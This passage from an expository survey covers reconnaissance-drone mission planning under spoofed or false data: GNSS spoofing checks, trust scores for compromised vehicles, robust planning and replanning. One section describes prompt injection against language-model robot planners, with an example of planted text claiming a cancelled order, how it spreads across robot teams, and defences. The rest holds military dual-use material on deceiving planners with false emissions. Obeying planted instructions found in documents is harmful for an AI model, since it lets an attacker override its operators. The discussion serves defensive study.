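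Lowering k catches smaller shifts, but more ordinary noise accumulates and causes false alarms. In the paper's slow attack, the test based on the receiver's clock never fired, and a separate monitor had to detect the spoofing.

Delay matters because the vehicle keeps following the plan until the false data is detected. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier cumulative method that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m/s, by which time the position was 75 m wrong. Another method, for ground vehicles with cheap motion sensors, took three minutes. Both methods compared positions, whereas the 2022 paper compares motion sensor readings with the signal's carrier phase. The carrier phase is the point the radio wave has reached in its cycle, and it responds to movements of a few centimetres.

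### Independent sensors and authenticated signals

Motion sensors are useful here because a false radio signal can't change the accelerations and turns they measure. Their errors build up over time, so they are better at exposing a sudden jump than a drift lasting an hour. Matching camera views of the ground with stored images can correct the accumulated error, provided the camera has a clear view and the images are still accurate. Radio beacons on the ground provide another source of position data, and the European action plan calls for improving their coverage as a backup to satellites.

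Clock errors can also reveal false signals, because a receiver calculates its clock error along with its position and false signals can disturb both. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) combines many readings of clock drift into one test, though it assumes that the receiver is stationary. EASA advises crews to compare satellite time with other clocks and, where possible, to monitor their position with navigation aids that don't use satellites.

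Several drones can also measure the distances between them by radio. If satellite navigation places two drones 50 m apart while the radio link measures 800 m, at least one of the satellite-derived positions is wrong. This check fails if the false signals shift both drones' positions by the same amount in the same direction, because the distance between those positions still matches the radio measurement.

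Authentication uses cryptography to show where a signal came from. The European Galileo satellites, for example, add authentication data to their open navigation messages, and receivers can check that data using cryptographic keys. This makes forging a message much harder. It doesn't stop jamming, and someone who records a genuine signal and retransmits it later can still mislead a receiver that checks the message but not its time of arrival.

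Digital signatures similarly protect reports between vehicles by stopping an outsider from forging a report from a friendly drone. But if the enemy controls the drone itself, its false reports will have valid signatures.

### Trust scores for vehicles

The planner can also judge a vehicle by its record. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) simulated a fleet that picks up and drops off passengers in San Francisco, with requests patterned on real taxi records and a road network of 1,026 intersections within 1.5 km of the financial district. Most runs had 35 honest vehicles, about the smallest fleet that could keep up with demand. Compromised vehicles reported false positions to attract requests, then picked up nobody. Each run covered two simulated days in one-minute steps, and the results were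 averages over 100 samples of demand.

The monitor keeps two scores for every vehicle. The location score measures confidence in the reported position, from 0 to 1. Francos and colleagues studied normal and spoofed signals using about 158,000 observations from a drone and 69,000 from ground vehicles, including features such as signal strength and the number of satellites in view. In the simulation, a vehicle's score tends to fall as its reported position moves further from a trusted reference. The monitor averages the score over 67 minutes and classes a vehicle as adversarial below 0.6729, suspect between 0.6729 and 0.7629, and cooperative above 0.7629.

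The behaviour score counts results:

trust = α / (α + β)

Good results increase α and bad results increase β. Both start at 1, so a new vehicle has a score of 0.5. A successful pickup adds 0.25 to α. An expired request adds 0.25 to the β of the last vehicle assigned to it. The same penalty applies to any vehicle that should have reached the passenger before the request ended but didn't. The monitor classes a vehicle as adversarial when its score falls to 0.1 and the statistical confidence is high enough. For a vehicle that never collects anyone, that takes 32 penalties, although a single expired request can bring two.

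The monitor removes a vehicle for one bad score but requires two good scores to count it as cooperative. Suspect vehicles stay in the plan until the evidence is clearer. When the monitor removes a vehicle, the planner cancels its assignments and never uses it again.

Without the monitor, one compromised vehicle could destabilise the whole fleet of 35 if it could report a position far enough from its real one. The number of unserved and cancelled requests then kept growing. The location score caught some compromised vehicles early, but worked less well when the false positions were close to the true ones. The behaviour score took longer but caught vehicles that the location score had missed. Using both scores left the fewest compromised vehicles in service and produced the lowest cost. It removed few honest vehicles by mistake, while the behaviour score alone removed none in that comparison.

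Undetected compromised vehicles particularly harmed rollout, a planning method that simulates future demand before choosing each assignment. Rollout normally improves on a simpler method that matches vehicles with requests, but it could do worse here because its simulations relied on pickups that the compromised vehicles would never make. Removing those vehicles wasn't always enough, because waiting passengers had already accumulated. Even with the monitor, the fleet could remain unstable when the planner looked only ten minutes ahead, but looking twenty minutes ahead made it stable in the reported comparison. With 49 honest vehicles, one compromised vehicle and planning thirty minutes ahead, the fleet had enough spare vehicles to recover, and rollout beat the simpler method on cost, waiting requests and cancellations.

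The spoofing data were real, but the attacks on the fleet were simulated, and the simulator used each vehicle's true position as the trusted reference. A real monitor would need an independent source for that position. The compromised vehicles also couldn't create new identities or mix good service with bad. Francos and colleagues acknowledge that congestion, faulty hardware or lost communications can look like sabotage. They suggest temporarily quarantining suspect vehicles or lowering their priority instead of removing them permanently.

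The behaviour score suits a fleet with hundreds of short jobs. The drone in the river example has only two photographs to take, so it can't produce the dozens of failures the monitor needs to classify it. A military version would need to check smaller things, such as whether the drone reaches each waypoint on time and whether its pictures match the reported location.

### Planted text and language-model planners

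A language model receives both its orders and the documents it reads as text, so it may follow an instruction inside a document as if it were an order. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. For example, a message from an unverified source might claim that headquarters has cancelled the photograph of bridge A. The tests described above cannot check this claim because the message contains no position or speed to compare with a prediction.

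*AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists several ways planted text can reach a robot: typed messages, writing seen by a camera, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other agents. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) adds the network link between robot and model, where an attacker can change the outgoing sensor data or the commands coming back. Authenticating that link protects against such changes, but not against planted writing that the robot's camera photographs.

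The instructions can also spread through a team. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes simulated robots that shared one prompt to a language-model planner. Attacks reduced the number of tasks completed, and unwanted actions spread from the attacked robot to its teammates. Making a separate model call for each robot reduced the spread but didn't stop it, because the robots still shared a memory.

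Filters provide some protection. *PROTEA* (2026) describes an existing defence, RoboGuard, which applies general safety rules to the robot's actual surroundings and removes unsafe plans. *PROTEA* also cites a finding that many defences either miss a large share of attacks or raise too many false alarms. A plan can also be harmful without breaking a safety rule, such as when the robot flies home early without the photographs the commander needs.

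A stronger approach is to give documents no authority over the plan. One model reads the document and fills in fixed fields for the object, place, time of observation and source. The planner sees only those fields, and takes its goals and limits from authenticated orders. No field holds a sentence about cancelling the mission, so the planner never sees it. The document can still introduce a false sighting, but the software can test that sighting like any other report. The protection disappears if there is a field for general remarks and the planner reads it.

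### The cost of false alarms

Stricter tests reject more true reports. At the 1 per cent level, a test that runs once a second rejects about 36 good positions per hour for each vehicle. Losing single positions does little harm, but 36 alarms an hour would soon exhaust an operator. Raising the threshold from 9.21 to 27.6 cuts false alarms to about one every twelve days and raises the distance limit from 15 m to 26 m, but the looser test misses more deception. If a false position is 10 m from an accurate prediction, the strict test rejects it about one time in five and the loose test about one time in a thousand.

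The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common false reports are. Suppose one report in 1,000 is false, and a test catches 90 per cent of false reports while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of true ones. Of 100,000 reports, it flags 90 false ones and 999 true ones, so deleting everything it flags would discard about eleven true reports for each false one. If one report in ten is false, the same test flags 9,000 false reports and 900 true ones. Software can therefore give alarms more weight in places with known interference, such as the regions that EASA lists on its website.

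When software tests reports against its own predictions, true reports are most likely to fail when something unexpected has happened, which is also when the planner most needs them. Suppose an air-defence vehicle turns off the road the software expected it to follow. If the test rejects the first sighting on the new road, the prediction continues along the old one. The next sighting is even further from the prediction and fails as well. The system can keep rejecting accurate reports while its estimate of the vehicle's position gets steadily worse.

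Setting a surprising report aside is safer than deleting it. The software can keep both possible positions in the belief state, send a sensor to look, and restart the track if reports from different sources support the new position. The planner may have to act before anyone can check the report, and choosing a plan that tolerates undetected deception is a separate problem.

The right response to a warning depends on the harm from each mistake. Ignoring a true warning about the air-defence vehicle could lead to the loss of the drone, while believing a false one might add a ten-minute detour, so it makes sense to act on fairly weak evidence. But an enemy can exploit this caution. *AuthGuard-R* describes attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or distracted. Warnings that make the plan flip back and forth cause further trouble. The system can instead respond to a warning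 with a short hold and an order to check the area, and hold for longer only if another source confirms the danger.

People also adapt to false alarms. Hunt (2026) reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that spoofing sets off "pull up" warnings on aircraft flying at safe altitudes, and that pilots sometimes switch off the terrain alarms. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will lose trust in these systems. Following a false alarm is also risky. EASA reports that some crews have climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers, and notes that a terrain warning takes priority over a warning of other traffic.

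### Several reports from one source

Extra confirmation helps only if the sources can be wrong independently. Hunt describes how one false GPS signal can affect an aircraft's map, clocks and weather radar. A pilot who finds that the map and the terrain warning agree may be seeing the same false position twice. EASA therefore recommends that, before flying into affected areas, operators ensure that backup systems don't depend on satellite navigation.

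Reports from the ground can have the same problem. Suppose the air-defence vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being at bridge A, and a scout is nine times as likely to report seeing it there if it is there as if it isn't. One sighting raises the probability to 50 per cent. A second independent sighting of the same quality would raise it to 90 per cent, and a third to nearly 99.

But if the scout's message also appears in a brigade summary and an ally's database, and the software counts all three, it will report a probability of nearly 99 per cent when the evidence supports only 50. An adversary could then produce near-certainty by deceiving or bribing one scout. Provenance lets the software recognise the copies and count them once. Where the origin is missing, the software should count two similar reports as one until someone can show that different observers made them. Even separate observers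 can make the same mistake, since two scouts looking at the same inflatable launcher will both report a real one.

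## Planning when the data may be wrong

Expiry times and consistency tests catch only some bad data, so a planner still has to choose a route knowing that a report it relies on may be false. Suppose the drone can reach the bridges by a northern or a southern route, and a report gives the position of the air-defence vehicle. The northern route is faster and stays well clear of the reported position, but it has little cover if the vehicle is somewhere else. The chances of success, invented for this example, are:

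| Route | Report is right | Report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| South | 0.80 | 0.75 |

### Three ways to choose

The planner can pick the route with the higher expected success. If q is the probability that the report is wrong, the two routes have these chances:

north = 0.90 − 0.40q

south = 0.80 − 0.05q

The two routes are equally likely to succeed when q is 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29 per cent. The northern route is better below that threshold, and the southern route is better above it. The threshold depends on how much each mistake lowers the chance of success. Flying south when the report is right lowers it by 10 percentage points, while flying north when the report is wrong lowers it by 25.

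A report can cross this threshold quickly as it ages. With the half-life formula and figures used earlier for the scout's sighting, the north loses its advantage in under five minutes.

A commander may instead set a limit on the probability of failure, known as a chance constraint. The *PRO-SPECT* planner's cap on risk works this way. The planner then optimises something else within the limit, such as flight time. If the limit is 25 per cent, the faster northern route qualifies until q reaches 37.5 per cent. When q is between 29 and 37.5 per cent, the planner picks the northern route to save time, although the southern route is more likely to succeed. With a limit of 15 per cent, the northern route qualifies only up to a q of 12.5 per cent and the southern route never does. Above that value of q, the software has to report that no route meets the limit, and the commander must relax the limit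 or call off the flight.

Robust planning picks the option with the best worst-case result over a stated set of possibilities. If the set includes both a right and a wrong report, the worst result is 0.50 in the north and 0.75 in the south, so this rule picks the south even if the report has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

The advantage is that the planner doesn't need to know q, which is hard to estimate when an enemy decides whether to send a forgery. But someone still has to choose the set. If staff can justify an upper limit of 20 per cent for q, the worst results over that range are 0.82 in the north and 0.79 in the south, so the rule picks the north. If they can only justify a limit of 40 per cent, it picks the south, by 0.78 to 0.74.

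### Planning several steps ahead

A real mission involves a series of choices, and each one affects which options remain. Planners often represent this as a Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probability of reaching each next state after each action. A robust Markov decision process replaces those exact probabilities with a set of possible ones. The best worst-case value of being in a state is:

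V(s) = maxₐ min_P [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ], with P in U(s, a)

Here s is the current state, such as the drone's position and remaining battery, and a is an action the drone could take. U(s, a) is the set of probability models that the planner treats as possible for that state and action, and P is one of them. P(s′) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and the sum covers all next states. The immediate reward is r(s, a), and V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For each action, the planner finds the model that gives the lowest value, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

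The formula has V on both sides, so the software starts with a guess and recalculates every state's value until the numbers stop changing. This is efficient only when the set is restricted in certain ways. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the worst case in one state doesn't depend on the worst case in another. The formula above also treats the worst case for each action separately.

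This assumption can make a plan more pessimistic than the facts justify. The planner may assume that the air-defence vehicle is at bridge A when it evaluates a flight to A, and at bridge B when it evaluates a flight to B. The calculation then counts the threat against both flights, although one vehicle can't guard both bridges at once.

### Shrinking the set during a mission

A planner with a fixed ambiguity set stays equally cautious throughout a mission, whatever the drone learns along the way. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) describes a planner that narrows the set as observations arrive. Choi and Li designed it for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which would fly autonomously or semi-autonomously alongside crewed aircraft.

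The aircraft flies between surveillance locations and takes sensor readings there. Each location has one type of threat from a list prepared by intelligence staff, such as a radar that transmits continuously, a radar that switches on and off, or a passive sensor. For each type, the list gives the probability of each reading and the probability that the threat will detect the aircraft.

At the start, every type is possible at every location, and the planner prepares for the worst of them. After each reading, the software uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types that fit the reading best. It permanently rules out a type when that type's probability falls below a low threshold, or when another type's probability at the same location passes a high one.

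Choi and Li prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plan's true expected value is no lower than the worst-case value the planner calculated, where δ is the probability that the set for at least one location no longer contains the true threat. The guarantee covers the average result of a plan, so an individual flight can still end badly.

They compared this adaptive planner with two others in a simulation with 12 locations, three types of threat and four sensing modes. The nominal planner treated the most probable type at each location as certain. The fixed robust planner kept all three types in the set throughout. Each planner made 100 runs of up to 2,000 steps, with these average results:

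| Planner | Reward for observations | Times detected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The nominal planner collected the most information but lost far more through penalties for detection. The fixed planner always used the same cautious sensing mode, but threats detected it more than twice as often as they detected the adaptive planner. This was because each type of threat had a sensing mode that suited it, and the fixed planner never identified the type. The adaptive planner began with the cautious mode and changed to better ones as its set of possibilities shrank, mostly in the first 500 steps.

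The totals depend on how heavily the designers penalise detection. In a second simulation, with less regular sensor readings and a smaller immediate penalty, the adaptive planner again scored highest, with 4,417. The nominal planner scored −154 and the fixed robust planner −1,998, so constant caution scored lower than trusting the best guess. In a third experiment, on networks of 9 to 40 locations, the adaptive planner had the highest average total in every network. It also ran faster than the fixed planner in the first experiment, taking about 32 milliseconds per step against 47, because it had fewer possibilities to evaluate as the mission went on.

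These were favourable conditions for learning. The list always included the true threat, and the threats never changed type or responded to the aircraft. Each simulation covered only one aircraft.

### When the observations themselves are false

Choi and Li mention deceptive emissions as a reason for robust planning, but their simulated readings always come from the true threat's probability model. An enemy who can imitate a harmless threat could use the shrinking set against the planner.

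Suppose three types are equally likely, and the enemy transmits signals that are four times as likely under the harmless type as under either of the others. Four such readings raise the probability of the harmless type from 33 to over 99 per cent. If the software's upper threshold is 99 per cent, it then permanently removes the real threat from the set. The adaptive planner now behaves exactly like the nominal one at that location, with the wrong threat in its model.

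The theorem still holds, but its lower bound applies only while the true threat is in the set, so it no longer protects the aircraft. Staff can't rely on the planner's probabilities to estimate δ either. Those probabilities come from the false readings, so the estimated risk would be lowest when the deception had worked best. Choi and Li acknowledge that the plan can be biased if the set shrinks to the wrong type.

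The planner also fails to use detections as a warning. It updates the probabilities from sensor readings alone, and detections only add to a running penalty. Repeated detections at a supposedly harmless location would therefore not bring the dangerous type back into the set.

One remedy is to add a deceptive type to the list, which gives the same readings as the harmless type but is highly likely to detect the aircraft. The planner can't tell the two apart from the readings, so after the four false signals each has a probability of just under 50 per cent and both stay in the set. The planner remains cautious until it gets evidence that the enemy can't fake in the same way. However, it will be equally cautious at locations that really are harmless.

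Another remedy is to let the set grow again when detections or independent sensors contradict it. But the proof that the adaptive planner eventually matches one given the true threats would no longer apply, because it assumes that sets only shrink. An enemy could also imitate dangerous threats, causing false alarms that keep the set wide.

Researchers can also model the deception directly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) examines an adversary who plants false data in a system that keeps learning, choosing each item in response to what the system has learned so far. It treats the adversary's choices as a Markov decision process and calculates an upper limit on the average long-run damage. A comparable limit would let a mission planner account for how much harm false observations could do, instead of assuming that all observations are true.

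### Overlapping routes and reserves

Planners can also prepare for losses by giving several drones the same work. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, compared three ways to survey a dangerous area. They divided a map into small squares and gave each a probability that a drone crossing it would fail. A drone could observe everything within five squares, so visiting nine waypoints covered the whole area. The drones could not communicate in flight, and the mission succeeded only if the surviving drones returned with data on every square.

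The efficient strategy divided the waypoints among the drones, so every drone had to return. The robust strategy sent each drone to every waypoint by a different route, so only one had to return. The resilient strategy started with the efficient routes, then sent surviving drones along the routes of those that had not come back, until the data were complete or no drones were left.

The percentages below are calculated probabilities for the efficient and robust strategies, and results from 10,000 simulated missions for the resilient strategy:

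| Drones | Efficient | Robust | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 3 | 68.4 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| 4 | 66.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| 7 | 64.2 | 99.98 | 99.97 |

With three drones on the efficient routes, the chances of returning were 73, 96 and 97 per cent. All three had to return, so the mission's chance of success was the product of these figures, 68 per cent. Each robust route was riskier than any efficient route, with about a 71 per cent chance of return. But the mission failed only if all three drones were lost, and multiplying their chances of loss gives about a 2.4 per cent chance of failure. Gaiewski and colleagues also used this calculation to set a chance constraint, requiring at least a 99 per cent chance of success, and found that the robust strategy needed four drones.

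Full overlap is wasteful when most of the area is safe. One of the nine waypoints was much more dangerous than the others, with roughly a 14 per cent chance of losing a drone on the way there from the base. If a fourth drone repeated the riskiest of the three efficient routes, and the losses were independent, the chance of success would rise from 68 to about 87 per cent. This is well below the robust strategy's 99.3 per cent, but most of the drones would fly much shorter routes. Gaiewski and colleagues suggest studying such mixtures of the efficient and robust strategies, with several drones visiting only the more dangerous waypoints.

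Holding drones in reserve reduces losses because they fly only if the mission needs them. If two drones each have a 71 per cent chance of completing the whole survey, sending both at once gives about a 92 per cent chance of success and an average loss of 0.58 drones. Sending the second only if the first fails to return gives the same chance of success and an average loss of 0.37. But the second flight takes extra time, and an enemy who has just shot down a drone may be waiting for another on the same route. The resilient simulations assumed that preparing drones again took negligible time and that repeating a route did not make it more dangerous.

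The high success rates also depend on the drones failing independently. Suppose a single cause, such as a hidden jammer, has a 5 per cent chance of defeating every drone. Four drones on the robust routes then have about a 94 per cent chance of success instead of 99.3, and adding more drones cannot raise it above 95. The routes in the study visited the waypoints in different orders, but always used the same path between any two waypoints. A threat missing from the data on one of those paths could therefore endanger several drones.

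Gaiewski and colleagues randomly raised or lowered the failure probability of each map square by up to two percentage points. On ten altered maps, the robust strategy needed five or six drones to reach 99 per cent. It lost an average of 1.8 to 2.7 drones, depending on the map, while the resilient strategy lost 0.7 to 0.8. The test shows that small differences in risk can change the size of the fleet. It doesn't show how drones fare when they follow a plan based on the wrong map, because the researchers planned new routes for each altered map. In this study, "robust" means able to tolerate lost drones, not false data.

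### Contingency branches

A contingency branch is an alternative that planners prepare in advance, together with the condition for using it. In the example, the drone might fly towards the point where the northern and southern routes separate. If a scout confirms the vehicle's reported position by 09:55, the drone takes the northern route. Otherwise, it takes the southern route.

Each branch needs a condition that the drone can observe, a deadline, enough battery for either choice, and a default if no message arrives. The default matters because the enemy may jam the link that carries the confirmation. A branch that depends on the drone's own camera would work without a link, so it would suit missions like those in the fleet study, where drones couldn't receive new orders.

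Branches let staff check the alternatives before take-off, when they have more time. But a plan that covers every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 versions, so planners have to reserve branches for the few uncertainties that would change the route. They also have to choose where the routes split. A later split gives the scout more time to report, but may add distance or bring the drone within the vehicle's range before it turns.

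An enemy who can forge the confirming message can choose which branch of the plan the drone follows. Since wrongly flying north lowers success by 25 points and wrongly flying south lowers it by 10, the drone should need stronger evidence to go north. For example, it could require confirmation from two sources that don't share a sensor or a relay.

### When another look is worth its cost

Before choosing a route, the commander could send a second drone to check the vehicle's position. If the check were always accurate, the first drone would fly north when the report was right and south when it was wrong, so its chance of success would be 0.90 − 0.15q. The value of the check is the difference between this and the chance of success on the better route without it.

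A perfect check helps most when the options have nearly equal chances of success. At a q of 29 per cent, it raises the chance of success by about 7 percentage points. At 5 per cent it adds only 1.25 points, because the drone would normally fly north anyway and be right to do so. At 90 per cent it adds 1 point.

A less reliable check improves the chance of success by less. Suppose the second drone gives the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the report is right or wrong. With q at 30 per cent, the check raises the chance of success from 78.5 to 82.6 per cent. With q at 5 per cent, it adds nothing, because neither answer would change the plan. Even if the second drone contradicts the report, the probability that the report is wrong rises only to about 17 per cent, so the north remains the better choice.

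The commander can compare the gain from the check with the losses it may cause by measuring both in points of mission success. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of shooting down the second drone, and the commander would give up 20 points to avoid losing it. The expected loss is then 2 points. When q is 30 per cent, the 80 per cent reliable check is worthwhile if the delay reduces mission success by no more than another 2 points.

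A strict worst-case planner would never give up anything to get this information. In the worst case, a perfect check shows that the report was wrong, and the drone has to fly south with a 75 per cent chance of success. It has the same chance if it flies south without checking.

### The price of caution

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it is too cautious. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't change in response to the drone's plan, so preparing only for the worst wind may be too conservative. In the route example, if only 5 per cent of reports are wrong, always flying south means about eight fewer successes per hundred missions. On missions where the report is wrong, flying south succeeds 25 more times per hundred. Whether that protection is worth the lost successes depends on how often the enemy deceives the planner and how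 bad a failure would be.

Worst-case plans can also be predictable. An enemy who knows the rule can expect the drone from the south and move the vehicle there, after which the 75 per cent figure no longer applies. If the planner includes every possible threat in its set, however unlikely, a single decoy in the north may be enough to keep the drone away.

Adaptive sets reduce the performance lost to caution when observations are accurate, but they need protection against false ones. Abate and colleagues offer a more modest improvement that keeps the worst-case guarantee intact. When several plans have the same worst-case value, their method chooses one that no other plan can match in every possible case and beat in at least one. In one of their examples, a system can try two actions to reach a rewarding state, and one is always twice as likely to succeed as the other. In the worst case both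 probabilities are zero, so ordinary robust planning rates the actions equally, while the added rule picks the better one. The rule would also choose a free, perfect check of the vehicle's position, because checking does as well as flying south if the report is wrong and better if it is right.

Designers can also adjust how cautious a plan is by limiting how many things it allows to go wrong at once. Suppose a plan relies on ten reports, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Preparing for all ten to be wrong would probably rule out every useful route. Preparing for any two to be wrong covers about 93 per cent of cases. Designers should base the limit on the number of independent sources, not messages, since an enemy who controls a shared relay could falsify all ten reports together.

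Planning software can choose routes at random to make them harder to predict. Suppose an enemy has one vehicle and can guard either of two roads. A drone has a 50 per cent chance of getting through on the guarded road and a 90 per cent chance on the other. If the drone always takes the same road, the enemy will guard it, and the chance of success is 50 per cent. If the software picks each road with equal probability, the chance is 70 per cent wherever the vehicle is, as long as the enemy doesn't learn the choice before placing the vehicle.

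Some planning models don't capture this benefit. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains that random choice can't improve the worst-case result when each action has its own set of possibilities, but may do so when the actions in a state share one set. In a model that treats the roads separately, the enemy can in effect guard both at once, so choosing between them at random doesn't help. A model that includes the enemy's limit of one vehicle shows the gain from 50 to 70 per cent.

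Random choice doesn't help with every pair of routes. In the original example, a wrong report makes both routes worse but the southern route is still better, so flying north some of the time only lowers the worst-case result. Random choice is also harder to justify to the people responsible for the mission. Grand-Clément points out that it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and asks how anyone would explain this to practitioners. The commander could approve a short list of routes beforehand and let the software choose among them.

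The software should normally make that choice once per flight, since a new draw at every update could send the drone back and forth. Noisy data can cause similar reversals even without deliberate randomness, so Alighanbari, in *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs*, combined robust planning with a method that damps changes to the plan.

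## When to replan and how much of the plan to change

A plan that allows for false reports still has to change when the situation does. The drone in the river example may receive dozens of reports an hour, most of which don't affect its two photographs. The convoy has to keep rereading its orders if the planner issues a new plan after each report, but the drone stays on a route that no longer makes sense if it replans too rarely. The planner also has to choose how much of the old plan to keep, which affects everyone who was relying on it.

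### Clocks, events and estimates of gain

The simplest trigger is a clock, which starts the planner every T minutes whatever has happened. A change that occurs at a random moment then waits T/2 minutes on average before the planner takes it into account. Shorter intervals reduce the wait but use more time for planning. Suppose each run costs c minutes of useful work, important changes arrive at a rate of λ per minute, and each minute on an outdated plan wastes w minutes. The average loss per minute is roughly:

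loss = c/T + λwT/2

This is smallest when T = √(2c/λw). If c and w are both 1 and an important change comes every 50 minutes, the best interval is 10 minutes. Nothing important will then have changed before about four in five runs. If changes come four times as often, the best interval falls to 5 minutes.

An event trigger starts the planner as soon as a report contradicts one of the plan's assumptions, and otherwise leaves the plan alone, but it depends on reports arriving. If the enemy jams the relay, a clock still starts the planner, and by then the air-defence vehicle's possible positions may cover so much ground that the current route looks unsafe. Designers can give an event trigger the same protection by treating the expiry of information as an event, so that the planner runs when the last sighting of the vehicle becomes too old to support the route, even if no new report has arrived.

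A third kind of trigger weighs the likely gain from replanning against its cost:

replan if p × g > c

Here p is the probability that another run would find a better plan, g is the average improvement if it does, and c is the loss from replanning. Suppose a scout reports that a shorter way home from bridge B may be open, and that route has a 30 per cent chance of saving ten minutes. The expected gain is three minutes. Replanning is worthwhile if it takes one minute of hovering. But if the convoy also needs five minutes to absorb the new orders, the time lost rises to six minutes and the drone should keep its plan.

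Ideally, the planner would run only when the result would change the plan, but nobody can be sure of that without running it, so designers have to estimate p and g from past missions, simulations or a quick approximate calculation. These estimates also depend on the operating picture, so a false report can make a pointless change look valuable.

A system can combine all three methods by having an event prompt a quick estimate of the gain from replanning, with a timer set to a long interval as a backup. The simulated drone in *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* used events and gain estimates, which is why fewer than half of its evaluations led to a new route.

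### Recording what each task depends on

An event trigger needs a list of the plan's assumptions. For the bridge mission, the list might look like this:

| Task | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Photograph bridge A at 10:00 | The vehicle is out of range of the route to A; the sky over A is clear |
| Photograph bridge B at 10:20 | The vehicle is out of range of the route to B; the sky over B is clear |
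| Deliver both photographs by 10:45 | The relay works; the commander still has to choose a bridge |

If the air-defence vehicle moves 2 km further east, every entry in the table still holds, so the system can ignore the report. Cloud over bridge B does matter, because it prevents the second photograph and therefore the delivery of both. The entries should describe acceptable ranges, because if the first one gave the vehicle's exact position, every movement would trigger a replan.

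Software can build such a list while it plans. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFixer, which repairs plans made by a hierarchical planner. For each condition a task needs, the planner stores a causal link ⟨e, p, t⟩, where e is the action that made fact p true and t is the task that relies on p. When something unexpected makes p false, SHOPFixer looks up the first task that needs it. If no remaining task does, the plan continues unchanged.

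These records can cause unnecessary repairs. Suppose a task needs any one of three relays, and the software records only the first one it finds. If that relay fails, the software will flag the task even though the other two still work. Goldman and colleagues tolerate such errors because finding the exact set of affected tasks could take far more computation. Failing to record an assumption is more dangerous. If nobody records that the drone's task depends on the commander still having to choose a bridge, the drone will keep taking photographs after the convoy has turned back.

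A causal link also shows only whether the plan can still work, not whether a better plan has become available. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, describes a method by Fritz and McIlraith that covers this case. Before the mission, their software attaches conditions to each step that, if met, ensure the plan is still the best one. It checks these conditions again when something unexpected happens, and plans from scratch if one fails.

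The northern route, for example, is the better choice only while the probability that the vehicle report is wrong is below about 29 per cent. If the system has recorded this threshold, it can ignore new information that raises the probability from 5 to 15 per cent, but must reconsider the route if the probability rises from 25 to 35 per cent.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that spends time reconsidering its plan has less time to carry it out. Kinny and Georgeff measured this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld. Pollack and Ringuette created the original Tileworld and described it in *Introducing The Tileworld* (1990). It puts a simulated robot in a changing and unpredictable environment, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the environment.

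In the simplified world, an agent moves around a grid and scores points by reaching holes. Its target hole may disappear while the agent is on the way, or a better one may appear nearby. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reviewing plans that were still good. But in a fast-changing world, cautious agents did better because they noticed new holes and stopped chasing ones that had vanished. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to work. Later experiments in a fuller version of Tileworld repeated and extended this work, and showed that the environment strongly affected how much an agent gained from filtering out options that conflicted with its current plan.

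Computing time matters less today. Choi and Li's surveillance planner needed a fraction of a second per step, so a drone could reconsider its plan constantly with almost no delay. But staff still need minutes to check a change, and a convoy needs time to act on it. Tileworld did not include these delays because nobody else relied on the agent's plan.

The Tileworld simulation also left out disasters. A bold agent, which rarely reconsiders its plan, lost only time and points when it chased a hole that had vanished, but a drone that sticks to a bad route may not come back. A mission planner can therefore reconsider rarely for small gains, such as saving two minutes on the way home, and more often for threats. With a single reconsideration rate for both, it would waste effort on small gains or react too slowly to threats.

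### Counting the changes

A planner can replace an existing plan or repair it. Planning from scratch uses the current situation and the goals and ignores the old plan. Plan repair changes only the parts that no longer work. If cloud covers bridge B until 10:30, a repair might keep everything else and have the drone wait ten minutes before the second photograph. A planner starting from scratch might also reverse the order of the bridges and send the drone home by another route.

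Plan distance measures how different the two plans are. The usual version adds the number of actions dropped from the old plan, Π, to the number that appear only in the new one, Π′:

D = |Π \ Π′| + |Π′ \ Π|

Suppose the old plan has ten actions. A repair that drops two and adds three has a distance of 5 from it. A new nine-action plan that shares four actions with the old one drops six and adds five, so its distance is 11. If a plan repeats an action, each occurrence counts separately.

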